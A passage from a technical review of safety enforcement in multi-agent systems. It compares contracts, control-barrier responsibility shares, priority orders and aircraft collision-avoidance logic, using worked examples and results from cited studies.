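The main example is a line of cars, in which each car must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the one in front. A shield for a middle car cannot guarantee this on its own, because the car behind might hit that car, which could then no longer control its distance to the car ahead. The shield can guarantee the distance if it can assume that the car behind will not hit its car. The rearmost car's shield needs no such assumption, so its guarantee comes first. The next car's shield relies on that guarantee to provide its own, and so on up the line. In every pair, the car behind has to keep the distance, as most drivers would expect.

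The order prevents circular reasoning. At the crossing, A might reason that it can go because B will prevent a collision, and B might reason the same about A. Each argument works if its assumption is true, but if both agents act on them, they crash. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let an agent rely only on promises made by agents earlier in the order. If B comes first, it has no promises to rely on and must promise to wait, so A may go. Coming first is a disadvantage here, whereas in Melcer's algorithm the first agent can gain the right of way.

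Separate shields are much faster to compute than a central one. For only three cars, computing a central shield was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. With the maximum gap reduced from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. A separate shield for the full 200-metre range took 6.5 seconds and was reused for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

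People still have to write the promises, which can give some agents extra duties. In a simulated chemical plant with ten linked storage units, the overall safety rule requires only units 9 and 10 to stay above empty, because they supply the consumers. Unit 9's outside supplier cannot meet the highest demand alone, so unit 9 also needs the units that feed it. The researchers therefore required all ten units to stay above empty. This makes the shields possible, but the upstream units now have to keep reserves for others. Brorholt and colleagues call finding suitable promises "an art" and leave automating it to future work.

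### Contracts that the agents certify together

Adalat and colleagues remove the need for a fixed order. They give each agent a local obligation, a rule about its own part in keeping the group safe, such as "B always waits". A contract lists one obligation for each agent. Any agent may rely on any other's obligation, even when the reliance is circular, because the algorithm checks the whole contract at once.

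The check requires that the obligations together imply the overall safety rule and that the agents can keep them using independent permitted sets. To test the second requirement, the algorithm combines the model of the environment with a monitor for each obligation. It starts with all the states of this combined model and removes those in which an agent has broken its obligation. It also removes a state if it cannot give every agent a non-empty permitted set such that every combination of choices from those sets leads to a remaining state. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. If the starting state remains, the algorithm certifies the contract.

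Circular promises are safe after this check because the agents start in a surviving state and every combination of permitted actions leads to another surviving state. The agents can therefore never reach a state in which one of them has broken an obligation. If two permitted sets relied on each vehicle to avoid the other, they would allow both vehicles to choose Go, and the algorithm would reject the pair.

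At the crossing, the contract in which B always waits lets A go. It allows A to go while B waits, which the most cautious approach had ruled out, but it excludes B going while A waits. A contract's permitted sets must also be safe in every combination, so this contract produces the same sets as Melcer's algorithm does when it favours A. The two methods differ in how the choice between A and B is made.

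### Choosing a contract by its return

Before training, the algorithm builds a library of certified contracts. A bandit algorithm then chooses among them, dividing its trials between the contract that has produced the highest team return so far and others that might produce a higher one. The team return is the total reward of all the agents.

The agents train under one contract for a block of five or ten runs. The bandit algorithm records the team return, gradually discounts older results because the agents are still learning, and gives each contract a score:

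score = average return + β × √(log(1 + total trials) / trials of this contract)

The second term raises the scores of contracts with few recent trials, and β sets by how much. Suppose β is 1. The contract in which B waits has an average return of 8 after nine trials, and the one in which A waits has an average of 7.5 after one. Their scores are about 8.5 and 9.0, so the algorithm tries the second contract again. If its return stays lower, the algorithm will eventually choose the first. Every contract in the library is safe, so a poor choice can only reduce the reward. The algorithm changes contracts only between runs.

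The team's total reward therefore decides which agent gives way. If A carries two parcels and B carries one, the team may earn more when B waits, in which case B will wait every time they meet. Adalat and colleagues prove that their method can preserve the best safe behaviour if the library contains a contract that permits it, but they do not prove that the bandit algorithm will settle on that contract.

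### Results from six tasks

The researchers tested 15 algorithms, with and without shields, on six tasks. Each setting had three training runs of a million steps.

| Task | Safety rule | Contracts considered | Contracts certified | Possible without contracts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | cars keep a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
| Connector | reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | no |
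| Flatland | no train gets deadlocked | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | no attempt to load food fails | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
| Pressure Plate | the runner can always get back | 2 | 1 | no |
| RWARE | unloaded robots make way | 1,369 | 16 | no |

The last column shows the strongest result. In three of the six tasks, no ordinary set of separate shields could enforce the rule, because each shield had to be safe against anything the other agents might do. In Pressure Plate, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through. The runner can enter only once the other two have committed to staying on their plates until it reaches the goal, because otherwise they might step off at any time.

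In the three tasks where ordinary separate shields worked, contracts improved the return and brought it close to that of a centrally controlled team with a shield. The paper plots these returns but doesn't tabulate them, and they come from only three runs. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields, between half an hour and just over an hour, not counting the time to build the library. The comparison used the most cautious kind of ordinary shield, so the experiment doesn't show whether contracts would also beat the permitted sets of Melcer and colleagues.

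In these tasks, the bandit algorithm has little influence over which agent yields. The rule in RWARE, a simulated warehouse, already requires an unloaded robot to make way for one carrying a requested shelf. Pressure Plate has fixed roles and only one certified contract. Across the six tasks, no library held more than two contracts with promises stricter than the safety rule. The simulator for Connector, a route-drawing task, also has a hidden priority, because it cancels the lower-numbered agent's move when two agents head for the same cell.

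Contracts also become harder to check as the number of agents grows, because the algorithm checks them on a model that includes the states of all the agents together. None of the standard test settings had more than three controlled agents. Brorholt and colleagues' shields for a line of ten cars are still the better evidence that separate shields can protect a larger group.

### What each method gives up, and who decides

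| Method | What it permits at the crossing | What decides who waits | Communication while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | all three safe joint actions | its rule for breaking ties | with every agent |
| Only what is always safe | both wait | nothing, since both wait | none |
| Enlarging permitted sets | one vehicle may go | starting action and order | none |
| Regional shields | all three, inside one region | who is already inside | within and between regions |
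| Ordered promises | one vehicle may go | the designers | none |
| Contracts | one vehicle may go | the team return | none |

At the crossing, every method without communication rules out at least one safe joint action. A better algorithm therefore cannot fully replace a message from A that it does not want to go. Contracts require some communication during training, when the agents must agree on a contract and may exchange figures on their returns.

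Most of these methods assume that the agents share a goal, and all of them assume that the agents stay within their permitted sets. Adalat and colleagues add up the agents' rewards, and Melcer and colleagues model a cooperative team with a single reward function. Brorholt and colleagues come closest to modelling separate interests, because each of their agents learns to reduce its own cost, which they note can make the total cost higher than necessary. But those agents still follow contracts that the designers wrote. If A and B belong to rival delivery firms, they have no team return to maximise, and B's owner gains nothing from a contract that makes B wait so that A can deliver sooner.

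## Splitting one correction into shares

When actions vary by degrees, as on the power line, the enforcer can correct several agents at once, but it then needs a rule for dividing the correction among them. Most research on such rules concerns robots and vehicles that must stay a minimum distance apart, and nearly all of it uses a tool from control engineering called a control barrier function.

### Barrier functions and the safety deficit

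A control barrier function summarises the state of the system in one number, h, which is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it is not. The enforcer limits how fast h may fall, and tightens the limit as h approaches zero. At zero, h may not fall at all, so a system that starts safe and respects the limit stays safe. Checking the limit requires only the current state, which avoids the huge search through possible states that makes central shields hard to compute. But Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024) note in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* that it is often difficult to find an h whose limit the agents can always respect.

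Suppose two robots face each other on a track, 3 metres apart, and must stay at least 1 metre apart. Let h be the distance between them in metres minus 1, so h is now 2. If the designer lets h fall by at most h per second, the robots' combined approach speed can be at most 2 metres a second now, 0.5 metres a second when they are 1.5 metres apart, and zero when they are 1 metre apart.

The limit applies to the two speeds together and does not determine which robot should slow down. Engineers write such a limit as

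Au ≥ b

Here u lists the controls of all the agents, such as their speeds, accelerations or power draws. A contains the effect of each control on safety, and b is the total effect that safety requires. On the track, let u₁ and u₂ be the speeds at which the robots approach each other. Each metre per second of either robot's speed lowers h by 1 per second, so A = (−1, −1), and b = −2.

If û stands for the intended controls, the safety deficit is

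S = b − Aû

When both robots intend to approach at 1.5 metres a second, Aû is −3 and S is 1, so the corrections must slow the pair by a total of 1 metre a second. If S is zero or negative, the intended actions are safe and the enforcer does not change them. On the power line, A = (−1, −1, −1) and b = −100. The requests for 20, 40 and 60 units give Aû = −120, so the deficit is 20.

Most vehicles control their acceleration and cannot change speed instantly, so engineers apply the same idea twice, first to the distance and then to the rate at which it shrinks. The result still has the form Au ≥ b, but b can now be positive. When it is, the agents have to brake or swerve to stay safe.

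### The smallest total change

A central enforcer can choose the safe joint action with the smallest total squared change from what the agents intended. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) starts from such an enforcer. Squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones with the same total, so this rule tends to spread a correction that the fewest-agents criterion would concentrate on one agent.

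With a single constraint, the split has a simple formula. Let Δᵢ be the change to agent i's control. The changes must satisfy A₁Δ₁ + A₂Δ₂ + … = S, and the enforcer wants the smallest possible Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …. To get a little more safety from agent i, it has to increase that agent's change in proportion to 1/Aᵢ, which raises the sum of squares in proportion to Δᵢ/Aᵢ. If this ratio were lower for one agent than for another, the enforcer could reduce the total by moving some of the work to the agent with the lower ratio. At the minimum, the ratio is therefore the same for everyone. Calling it k gives Δᵢ = kAᵢ, and putting this into the constraint gives k = S / (A₁² + A₂² + …). Agent i therefore contributes

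AᵢΔᵢ = S × Aᵢ² / (A₁² + A₂² + …)

If an agent has several controls, such as acceleration in two directions, Aᵢ is a list of numbers and the formula uses its squared length, ‖Aᵢ‖².

For two agents with A = (2, 1) and a deficit of 5, changing agent 1's control by one unit reduces the deficit twice as much as changing agent 2's.

| Rule | Changes | Contributions to safety | Total squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
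| Smallest total squared change | 2 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 5 |
| Agent 1's squared change counts four times | 1.25 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 7.8 |
| Agent 1 does everything | 2.5 and 0 | 5 and 0 | 6.25 |
| Agent 2 does everything | 0 and 5 | 0 and 5 | 25 |

The unweighted rule corrects agent 1 most because agent 1's action affects the danger most. This is efficient, but how much an agent can affect the danger has little to do with whether it caused the problem. Suppose car A is driving straight at car B, while B is moving at right angles to the line between them. If each car can only speed up or brake, B's braking does nothing at that instant to keep the cars apart, so A has to make the whole correction.

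The rule can also move a stationary agent. If one robot on the track is parked and the other approaches at 3 metres a second, the deficit is again 1. Both robots have the same leverage, so the enforcer slows the moving robot to 2.5 metres a second and makes the parked one back away at 0.5 metres a second.

Designers can adjust the split with weights. In the filter that Remy and colleagues describe, the enforcer multiplies each agent's squared change by a weight wᵢ before adding the results, so an agent with a larger weight changes less. Agent i's contribution is then proportional to Aᵢ²/wᵢ. In the example, giving agent 1 a weight of 4 exactly offsets its greater leverage, so the two agents contribute equally.

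The choice of units can act as a hidden weight. If the program records agent 1's speed in half-metres a second instead of metres a second, every change to it becomes twice as large a number, and the square of that number becomes four times as large. The enforcer then behaves as if agent 1 had a weight of 4. Teams of different machines have this problem even if all measurements are metric, because there is no natural way to compare a drone's acceleration with a crane's rotation.

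On the power line, all three users have the same leverage, so the unweighted rule cuts each by 6.67 units, and the smallest user loses the largest share of its request. The operator can instead cut every request by a sixth by setting each user's weight to 1 divided by its request.

With several constraints, or with limits on how hard an agent can brake, the simple formula no longer applies. The enforcer instead solves a quadratic program, which finds the values with the smallest sum of squares that satisfy a list of linear limits. Computers can do this quickly enough to control moving robots. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory where outside users run programs on real robots. Its barrier constraints change a user's commands only when a collision is imminent, and ten robots used them to swap positions.

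### Shares fixed in advance

A central enforcer needs to know what every agent intends at every moment, and agents may have reasons to misreport it. The alternative is to divide the limit b into responsibility shares. Agent i receives a share θᵢ and must satisfy its own constraint, Aᵢuᵢ ≥ θᵢb, which it can check without knowing what the others intend. If the shares sum to one, the separate constraints add up to the original one. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) proves that any such split keeps the system safe, even if the shares change over time, provided that every agent can meet its constraint.

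Equal shares are the usual choice. Remy and colleagues note that optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, a popular method for steering robots around each other, originally assumed that both agents were equally responsible. According to Sah and Keshavan, equal shares are also the standard way to decentralize the barrier constraints that Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017) developed in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*.

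Dividing the limit can give a different result from dividing the correction. On the track, an equal split allows each robot to approach at up to 1 metre a second. If both intend 1.5, both slow to 1, as under the smallest-change rule. But if one robot is parked and the other approaches at 3 metres a second, the parked robot is within its limit and can stay where it is. The moving robot has to slow to 1, although 2 would be safe. Like a cap on the power line, a fixed share is wasted if its holder does not use it. In return, an agent that stays within its share never has to give way to one that exceeds its own.

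In 2016, Wang and colleagues had already replaced equal shares with shares proportional to the robots' maximum accelerations, for teams that mix agile and cumbersome robots. If one robot can accelerate or brake at 3 metres per second squared and the other at 1, their shares are three quarters and one quarter. While the robots are far apart, b is negative and the agile robot gets most of the freedom to approach. Once b turns positive, it must do most of the braking.

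Their safety limit assumes that both robots brake. With 2 metres to spare, it lets these two approach each other at 4 metres a second, because their combined braking of 4 metres per second squared can stop the approach in 2 metres. The agile robot alone would need 2.7 metres, and the cumbersome one 8. If either robot brakes less than the limit assumes, the other cannot make up the difference.

Shares can also express a preference about who should yield. Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2022), in *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences*, give every agent a "personality" score, low for an egoistic agent and high for an altruistic one. For each pair, they calculate

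angle = 90° × own score / sum of both scores

share = cos²(angle)

The two angles add up to 90 degrees, so their squared cosines sum to one and the pair stays safe. Scores of 3 and 7 give angles of 27 and 63 degrees, and shares of about 0.8 and 0.2. In the paper's model, the agents control their speed directly, so b is never positive in a safe state and a larger share always means more freedom. On the track, the egoistic robot could approach at 1.6 metres a second and the altruistic one at 0.4.

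The shares depend only on the ratio of the scores. In a simulated motorway merge, two equally altruistic cars got stuck, as did two equally egoistic ones, because their shares were equal and neither car went first. When the scores differed, the more egoistic car merged first, even if the other was also fairly egoistic.

Unequal shares also helped a group of six robots swap places across a circle faster. They took 620 time steps with equal shares and 415 when each pair contained one egoistic and one altruistic robot. While the robots were untangling themselves in the middle, the altruistic ones took longer detours and travelled twice as far as the egoistic ones. Both runs also relied on a right-hand rule to get out of deadlocks, so the shares alone did not resolve the conflict.

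Lyu and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to assign personalities. Until someone answers it, the designer decides which agents yield by setting their scores, even though the scores are described in psychological terms.

### Shares learned from drivers

Remy and colleagues tried to infer the shares from human behaviour instead of choosing them. They define an agent's responsibility as its willingness to deviate from what it wants to do in order to keep the group safe. The weighted smallest-change rule predicts how much each agent deviates for a given set of weights. Remy and colleagues work backwards from recordings of drivers. They make an assumption about what each driver wanted to do, then search for the weights that bring the rule's predictions closest to what the drivers did.

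The recordings came from a driving simulator in which two people had to swap lanes within a short distance, with no traffic rule to settle who should go first. A small neural network learned to predict the weights from the cars' relative positions and speeds. Its design guaranteed that swapping the labels "car 1" and "car 2" would also swap the weights, so the order in which a program lists the cars could not give either one priority.

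When the researchers trained the network on cases where a faster car came from behind and overtook, it learned that the slower car yields. Training on the whole dataset gave a similar result because overtaking was common in it. When they trained it on cases where the cars started side by side at the same speed, sometimes one car had yielded and sometimes the other. The network averaged these examples and made both cars equally responsible in every situation, even though only one car yielded in each example.

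Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, address this by learning a probability distribution over weights. Their model can represent an even chance that one car or the other yields, instead of a certainty that both yield halfway. They trained it on five minutes of drone recordings from a real intersection. In one scene, a blue car was already crossing, a red car was waiting for it, and a green car was just arriving. As green approached, the model gave it more and more responsibility relative to red, as most drivers would expect given that red had arrived earlier.

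There is no record of the drivers' true responsibility to compare these figures with, so the researchers could only check whether the learned weights predicted how the cars moved. Over one second, the five versions of the model were wrong by 18 to 22 centimetres on average, compared with 41 centimetres when assuming that drivers simply did what they wanted. A model that predicted the drivers' accelerations directly, without using responsibility, had the lowest error, 14 centimetres. The weights therefore contain real information about driving, but they are an interpretation of it and not its most accurate description.

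The shares also depend on the assumed intentions. The 2026 study assumed that every driver wanted to travel at 10 metres a second, the highest speed in the scene, so a driver who slows down to look for a parking space appears to be giving way to someone. Because most cars in the recordings also kept a nearly constant speed, two of the five versions gave every car the same weight in every scene.

Even with perfect data, a learned share would only describe who yields, without justifying it. If drivers give way to people who force their way in, the model will assign those people little responsibility. An enforcer that copied the lane-swapping data would hold back the slower car because slower drivers tended to yield in a simulator. That may be a good way to make a robot's behaviour predictable to humans, but it doesn't show that the slower car ought to yield.

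### When an agent cannot deliver its share

A set of shares guarantees safety only if every agent can meet its own share. Suppose two robots must together produce 10 units of separating acceleration. Robot 1 can produce up to 8 and robot 2 up to 3, so together they can reach 10. But if the shares are equal, robot 2 must produce 5. Its local problem is then infeasible, meaning that no action satisfies all its constraints. Robot 2 has to fall back on something else, such as braking as hard as it can, and the safety guarantee no longer applies.

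The problem is most common in teams of dissimilar machines. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies five types of robot, from one that can accelerate in any direction to one that can only drive forwards and steer. Its method first bases the shares on how strongly each robot can accelerate towards its intended motion. A robot that can quickly get back on course does more of the avoiding, because a detour disrupts it less.

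The method then calculates which shares the two robots can physically deliver. In the example, robot 1 can take at most 80% of the work. It must take at least 70%, because robot 2 can do no more than 30%. If the first step gives robot 1 a share of 60%, the method raises it to 70%. If robot 1 could produce only 6 units, its upper limit would be 60%, below the lower limit of 70%, and no split would work because the robots together would be too weak.

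With 30 simulated robots crossing an 11-by-11-metre square, the share of robot time steps without a feasible action changed as follows.

| Robots | Equal shares | Capability-based shares | Capability-based, kept within physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.48% | 2.29% | 1.92% |
| Forward-only | 13.47% | 8.86% | 6.62% |
| Car-like | 2.89% | 1.52% | 1.86% |
| Able to move in any direction | 0.21% | 0.26% | 0.23% |

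The least manoeuvrable robots get most of the benefit, and the most manoeuvrable ones are hardly worse off. In a test with five real robots, one of each type, the more manoeuvrable ones also swerved more widely around the others.

In the same simulations, sharing responsibility let far more robots reach their goals. In one comparison method, each robot treated its neighbours as obstacles that might move in the worst possible way, so it took full responsibility for every conflict. In runs with 30 robots, about 1% reached their goals with this method, compared with 90% under the new one. They broke the distance rule less often, however, averaging 1 to 3 violations per run compared with 5 under the new method.

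Kim and colleagues point out that a robot can still have no workable action when it is in several conflicts at once. For example, suppose three robots are in a line, with the outer two closing in on the middle one. Each pair needs 4 units of separating acceleration, and each robot can produce 5. Equal shares require the middle robot to accelerate by 2 to the right, away from its left neighbour, and by 2 to the left, away from its right neighbour, which is impossible. Capability-based shares fail in the same way, because they are calculated one pair at a time and all three robots are equally strong. The solution is for the outer robots to provide all the separating acceleration, 4 units each, while the middle one continues as it was.

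### Shares that every agent can meet

Sah and Keshavan calculate the shares for all the conflicts together. For every agent and every constraint that it shares, they define a margin: what the agent can contribute minus what its share requires. A linear program, a standard type of optimization problem with only linear terms, then chooses the shares to make the smallest margin as large as possible:

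maximize t, subject to t ≤ Aᵢuᵢ − θᵢb for every agent in every constraint

The shares in each constraint must add up to one, and each agent's control must stay within its physical limits. In the line of three robots, equal shares leave the middle robot 2 units short. The program gives all the responsibility to the outer robots, which raises the smallest margin from −2 to 0, so every robot can comply. Each agent then receives its shares and finds the action closest to its intended one that satisfies its own constraints.

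They compared this program with equal and capability-based shares in simulations of 6 to 12 vehicles crossing a 5.2 by 5.2 metre square. The vehicles could accelerate only along their heading. In the mixed fleets, the strongest vehicle had up to four times the acceleration of the weakest. They ran each method on the same 160 tasks and used a central filter that corrected all the vehicles together as a reference. The table gives the percentage of infeasible time steps.

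| How the correction is divided | 6 vehicles | 12 vehicles | All mixed fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 28.9% | 68.4% | 51.0% |
| Capability-based shares | 23.9% | 68.0% | 49.2% |
| Linear program | 6.3% | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| Central filter | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |

Vehicles broke the safety distance in 118 of the 160 runs with equal shares, in 121 with capability-based shares and in 24 with the linear program. The overall constraints were the same each time, so this is strong evidence that the way a correction is divided affects safety. But vehicles still broke the distance in 15% of runs with the linear program, so it is far from guaranteeing safety.

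Capability-based shares did much worse here than in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. Part of the difference is probably due to how infeasibility was counted. Kim and colleagues count each robot separately, whereas this comparison appears to count a time step as infeasible if any vehicle is stuck. If each of 12 vehicles were independently stuck 5% of the time, at least one would be stuck in 46% of the steps. The vehicles were also more crowded, with up to 12 in less than a quarter of the area that 30 robots had in the other study. Crowding produces overlapping conflicts, which capability-based shares don't account for.

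The same mathematics can identify which conflict makes a situation infeasible, and it is seldom the obvious one. In 52 such situations, relaxing the constraint on the pair it identified made 94% of them solvable. Relaxing the constraint on the closest pair, or on the pair that seemed most at risk by either of two other simple measures, worked in only 4% to 6%.

All these results come from simulations, and Sah and Keshavan leave tests on real hardware to future work. Their method is not fully decentralized, because a single program computes the shares from the joint state, 50 times a second in the simulations. The program needs the positions, speeds and physical limits of all the vehicles, but each vehicle can keep its intentions private. Sometimes a central filter could keep the vehicles safe even though no set of shares would let each of them comply separately.

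The program does not prevent deadlock either. It ensures that every agent has some safe action, but that action may be standing still, so two vehicles can meet all their obligations while blocking each other forever. The program also does not account for how much a correction disrupts an agent's work, so a vehicle with plenty of room to manoeuvre will keep receiving the larger share even if its task is more urgent.

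### Giving one agent the whole constraint

Agents can waste effort if each one reacts to every conflict as though it had to resolve it alone. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025) avoids this by making one of the two agents in a conflict responsible for the whole constraint between them.

They choose that agent by a cooperative auction without payments. Each agent honestly bids its estimate of the squared change it would have to make to its control if it enforced the constraint alone, and the lower bidder makes the whole correction. With A = (2, 1) and a deficit of 5, agent 1 would have to change its control by 2.5 and agent 2 by 5, so the bids are 6.25 and 25 and agent 1 makes the correction. The smallest-change rule also gives most of the correction to the agent with the most leverage, but it still has agent 2 contribute.

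This raises the total squared change from 5 to 6.25 in the example, but each agent handles fewer constraints, which saves computation and makes it less likely that an agent has to satisfy two incompatible ones. An agent that physically cannot satisfy the constraint alone bids infinity. If neither agent can, both enforce the constraint until one of them can do so alone.

*Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) replaces the auction with a central calculation. A mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some answers must be whole numbers, marks each agent in each pair as responsible (1) or not (0). At least one agent in every pair must be responsible, and the program minimizes the sum of the estimated costs. To make this tractable, the paper assumes that the cost of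 one job does not depend on the agent's other jobs. It also sets no limit on the number of jobs. Under these assumptions the pairs do not affect one another, so the program picks the agent with the lower estimated cost in each pair, as the auction does when no agent has reached its maximum number of jobs. In the line of three robots, it could still give both conflicts to the middle robot if that robot's estimated cost for each conflict, taken separately, were lower than its neighbor's.

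The responsible agent has to assume something about the other agent's next move, whichever method assigns the job. Autenrieb and Spiller assume that agents with a communication link mirror each other's avoidance, and that an agent without one holds its course. The first assumption fits poorly with giving the job to only one agent. Suppose A and B need to brake by a combined 4 metres per second squared, and B gets the job. If B expects A to brake equally hard, B will brake at only 2. But A no longer has to enforce this constraint, so it may not brake at all, leaving the pair with half the braking it needs.

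The 2026 paper states that safety requires the assumption to be no more optimistic than what the other agent actually does. Assuming that A will hold its course can also be too optimistic, because A may have to swerve towards B to avoid a third vehicle, C. B could protect itself by assuming the worst about A, but it would then have to make a larger correction and might have no feasible action.

In a simulation with 100 agents, the mixed-integer method reduced the time until all of them reached their goals from 22.6 seconds to 7.5. In the baseline, each agent enforced every constraint itself, so the result shows the benefit of removing duplicated reactions, but not that assigning a whole correction to one agent is better than splitting it. Autenrieb and colleagues also left out acceleration limits in this test, so every agent could carry out any correction it was assigned, however large.

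## Priority orders and right of way

When one agent has to make the whole correction, the enforcer can choose that agent by comparing costs in each conflict, as in Autenrieb and Spiller's auction. A priority order instead ranks the agents beforehand, and the lower-ranked agent in any conflict gives way.

In a priority order, the highest-ranked agent keeps its intended action. The second takes that action as given and changes its own only if the two conflict. The third adapts to the first two, and so on. If A ranks above B at the crossing, B waits when both want to go but may go when A does not. This keeps all three safe joint actions available, unlike a permitted set that bars B from going, but B has to know what A intends.

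On the power line, the last user in the order bears the whole cut of 20 units.

| Order, highest rank first | Wants 20 | Wants 40 | Wants 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 60, 20, 40 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 60, 40, 20 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

Ranking makes the choice fast. Five agents with five moves each have 3,125 joint actions, but if they choose in order of rank, they examine at most 25 moves in total. Ranking also makes the choice predictable, since each agent only has to work around those ranked above it.

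A fixed order can starve the lowest-ranked agent, which may never move if higher-ranked traffic is steady. It can also keep the agents from finding a safe solution that exists. Suppose a corridor has five cells and is closed at both ends, with a passing bay beside cell 2. A starts in cell 1 and wants to reach cell 5, while B starts in cell 5 and wants to reach cell 1. If B ranks higher, A steps into the bay and B drives past. If A ranks higher, it drives straight on and passes the bay before B can get there, which traps B at the closed end. A could have waited in the bay while B passed, but the ranking doesn't require the higher-ranked agent to move aside.

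### Enforcers that take turns at the top

Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to keep the speed of a priority order without indefinitely blocking any agent. In *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, each agent has its own enforcer, which finds the agent's path and updates its rank. They contrast this with the earlier hierarchical cooperative A*, whose fixed ranks can force an agent to keep changing its plan without ever arriving.

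Agents share their plans only within a communication group, made up of agents close together or linked by a chain of others. Each agent shares its next ℓ moves, where ℓ is the look-ahead. If the plans conflict, the lowest-ranked agent involved looks for a new path first. If a conflict remains, the next one up does the same.

The pathfinder searches over combinations of a cell and a time. It rules out every combination that a higher-ranked agent will occupy, then looks for a route to the agent's goal that is at most a set number of steps longer than the shortest one. In one example, blue plans to move three cells left and green three cells down, and both would enter the same cell on their second move. Blue has the lower rank, so its enforcer sends it around green, which takes five moves instead of three. The example doesn't allow waiting, which would have added only one move.

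If there is no such route, the pathfinder returns a single safe step instead. An agent that is completely boxed in may not have a safe step either. Its enforcer then finds the shortest way to a free cell and makes every agent along it move one step, but it may never push the highest-ranked agent. Low-ranked agents can therefore sometimes move higher-ranked ones, which recovers some solutions that a strict ranking would miss. In a simulation with nine agents packed into a 3 by 3 square, the one in the middle escaped once it had reached the top rank and the others had moved out of its way.

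The ranks change as agents reach their goals. Each pair starts with a fixed order, and each agent records whether it has reached a goal since the two came into contact. If only one has reached a goal, it gives way. Once both have, they clear their records and return to the original order. In the example, green arrives after three moves and drops below blue, and the order switches back when blue arrives. A long journey counts as a series of goals ℓ moves apart, so an agent cannot hold its rank for the whole trip. But an agent that breaks down before reaching its goal stays above those that have reached theirs.

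Raju and colleagues prove that every agent eventually arrives. With n agents, others may push an agent far enough off course that it needs nℓ steps to reach its goal even after it gets the top rank. An agent that starts at the bottom may first have to wait for n − 1 others to finish, so the bound is

(n − 1) × nℓ + nℓ = n²ℓ

The paper's introduction describes the maximum deviation as linear in the number of agents, but the proof gives this quadratic bound. For three agents with a look-ahead of three, the bound is 27 steps. For 50 agents with a look-ahead of ten, it is 25,000 steps, which rules out permanent starvation but still allows long delays in tasks such as delivering a parcel.

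The proof also assumes that agents can wait in any cell and that the map stays connected if any single connection is removed. These assumptions exclude the corridor with one bay. On maps that meet them, the enforcers can keep the group safe whenever a comparable central shield could.

The researchers measured how long the enforcers took to resolve a detected collision on a 50 by 50 grid, adding up the times for all the enforcers that had to act.

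| Agents | Look-ahead | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.09 s | 0.28 s |
| 20 | 10 | 1.3 s | 25.8 s |
| 50 | 10 | 1.7 s | 83.5 s |
| 60 | 10 | 1.7 s | 102 s |

The slowest times occur when every agent interferes with every other and they must replan one after another. Even then, the time per agent is under two seconds, and with three agents it was the same on a 3 by 3 grid as on the large one. This is a large improvement on central shields, which can handle far fewer agents. But if each move takes a second, a look-ahead of ten moves gives only ten seconds' warning, so 83.5 seconds is too slow for moving vehicles. The published results include computing time but not how often each agent gave way or how far it strayed, so they don't show how fairly the changing ranks spread the burden in practice.

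Later methods set the ranking at different stages. Brorholt and colleagues settle it at the design stage, through an agreement on "who does what". When agents get stuck, *LLMDR* (2025) uses a language model to analyse the deadlock and assign new ranks. In one strategy, the agent farthest from its goal leads, and the others in its group try to stay where they are and let it through. In another, the agents move away from the centre of the jam. An algorithm called PIBT then turns the ranks into collision-free moves, one step at a time. Agents choose their moves in order of rank, and a lower-ranked agent that blocks a higher-ranked one temporarily inherits the higher rank so that it can get out of the way.

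### Aircraft

Airliners already use priority rules to coordinate their avoidance manoeuvres. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft and instructs the pilot to climb or descend if one becomes a threat. If both aircraft have the system, their manoeuvres must be compatible, because two aircraft that both climb may still collide. According to a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) booklet on TCAS II, one aircraft usually detects the threat slightly earlier. It chooses up or down based on their positions and movements, and sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite direction.

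Occasionally, both aircraft detect the threat at once and choose the same direction. The aircraft with the higher Mode S address, an identification number in its transponder, then reverses its choice. The address is unrelated to which aircraft is heavier or lower on fuel. But an arbitrary tie-break is easier to accept here than at the crossing, because the aircraft that yields does not have to stop. It only climbs instead of descending, or the reverse, typically by no more than 300 to 500 feet.

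Since version 7.0, the aircraft with the lower address can reverse its own manoeuvre if the situation changes, and the other must then reverse too. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) calls the lower-address aircraft the "master". Because of this rule, one proposed improvement to the reversal logic could help in only half of the cases in one problem class.

The system depends on pilots following its instructions. In a near miss over Japan in 2001 and a fatal collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, pilots did the opposite of what it instructed. If one pilot climbs as instructed and the other climbs against instructions, the aircraft gain no separation. Version 7.1 can detect this and reverse the instructions, so the pilot who obeyed has to change direction. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated the revised logic in more than eight million simulated encounters, partly to see how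 it performs when one pilot ignores the system.

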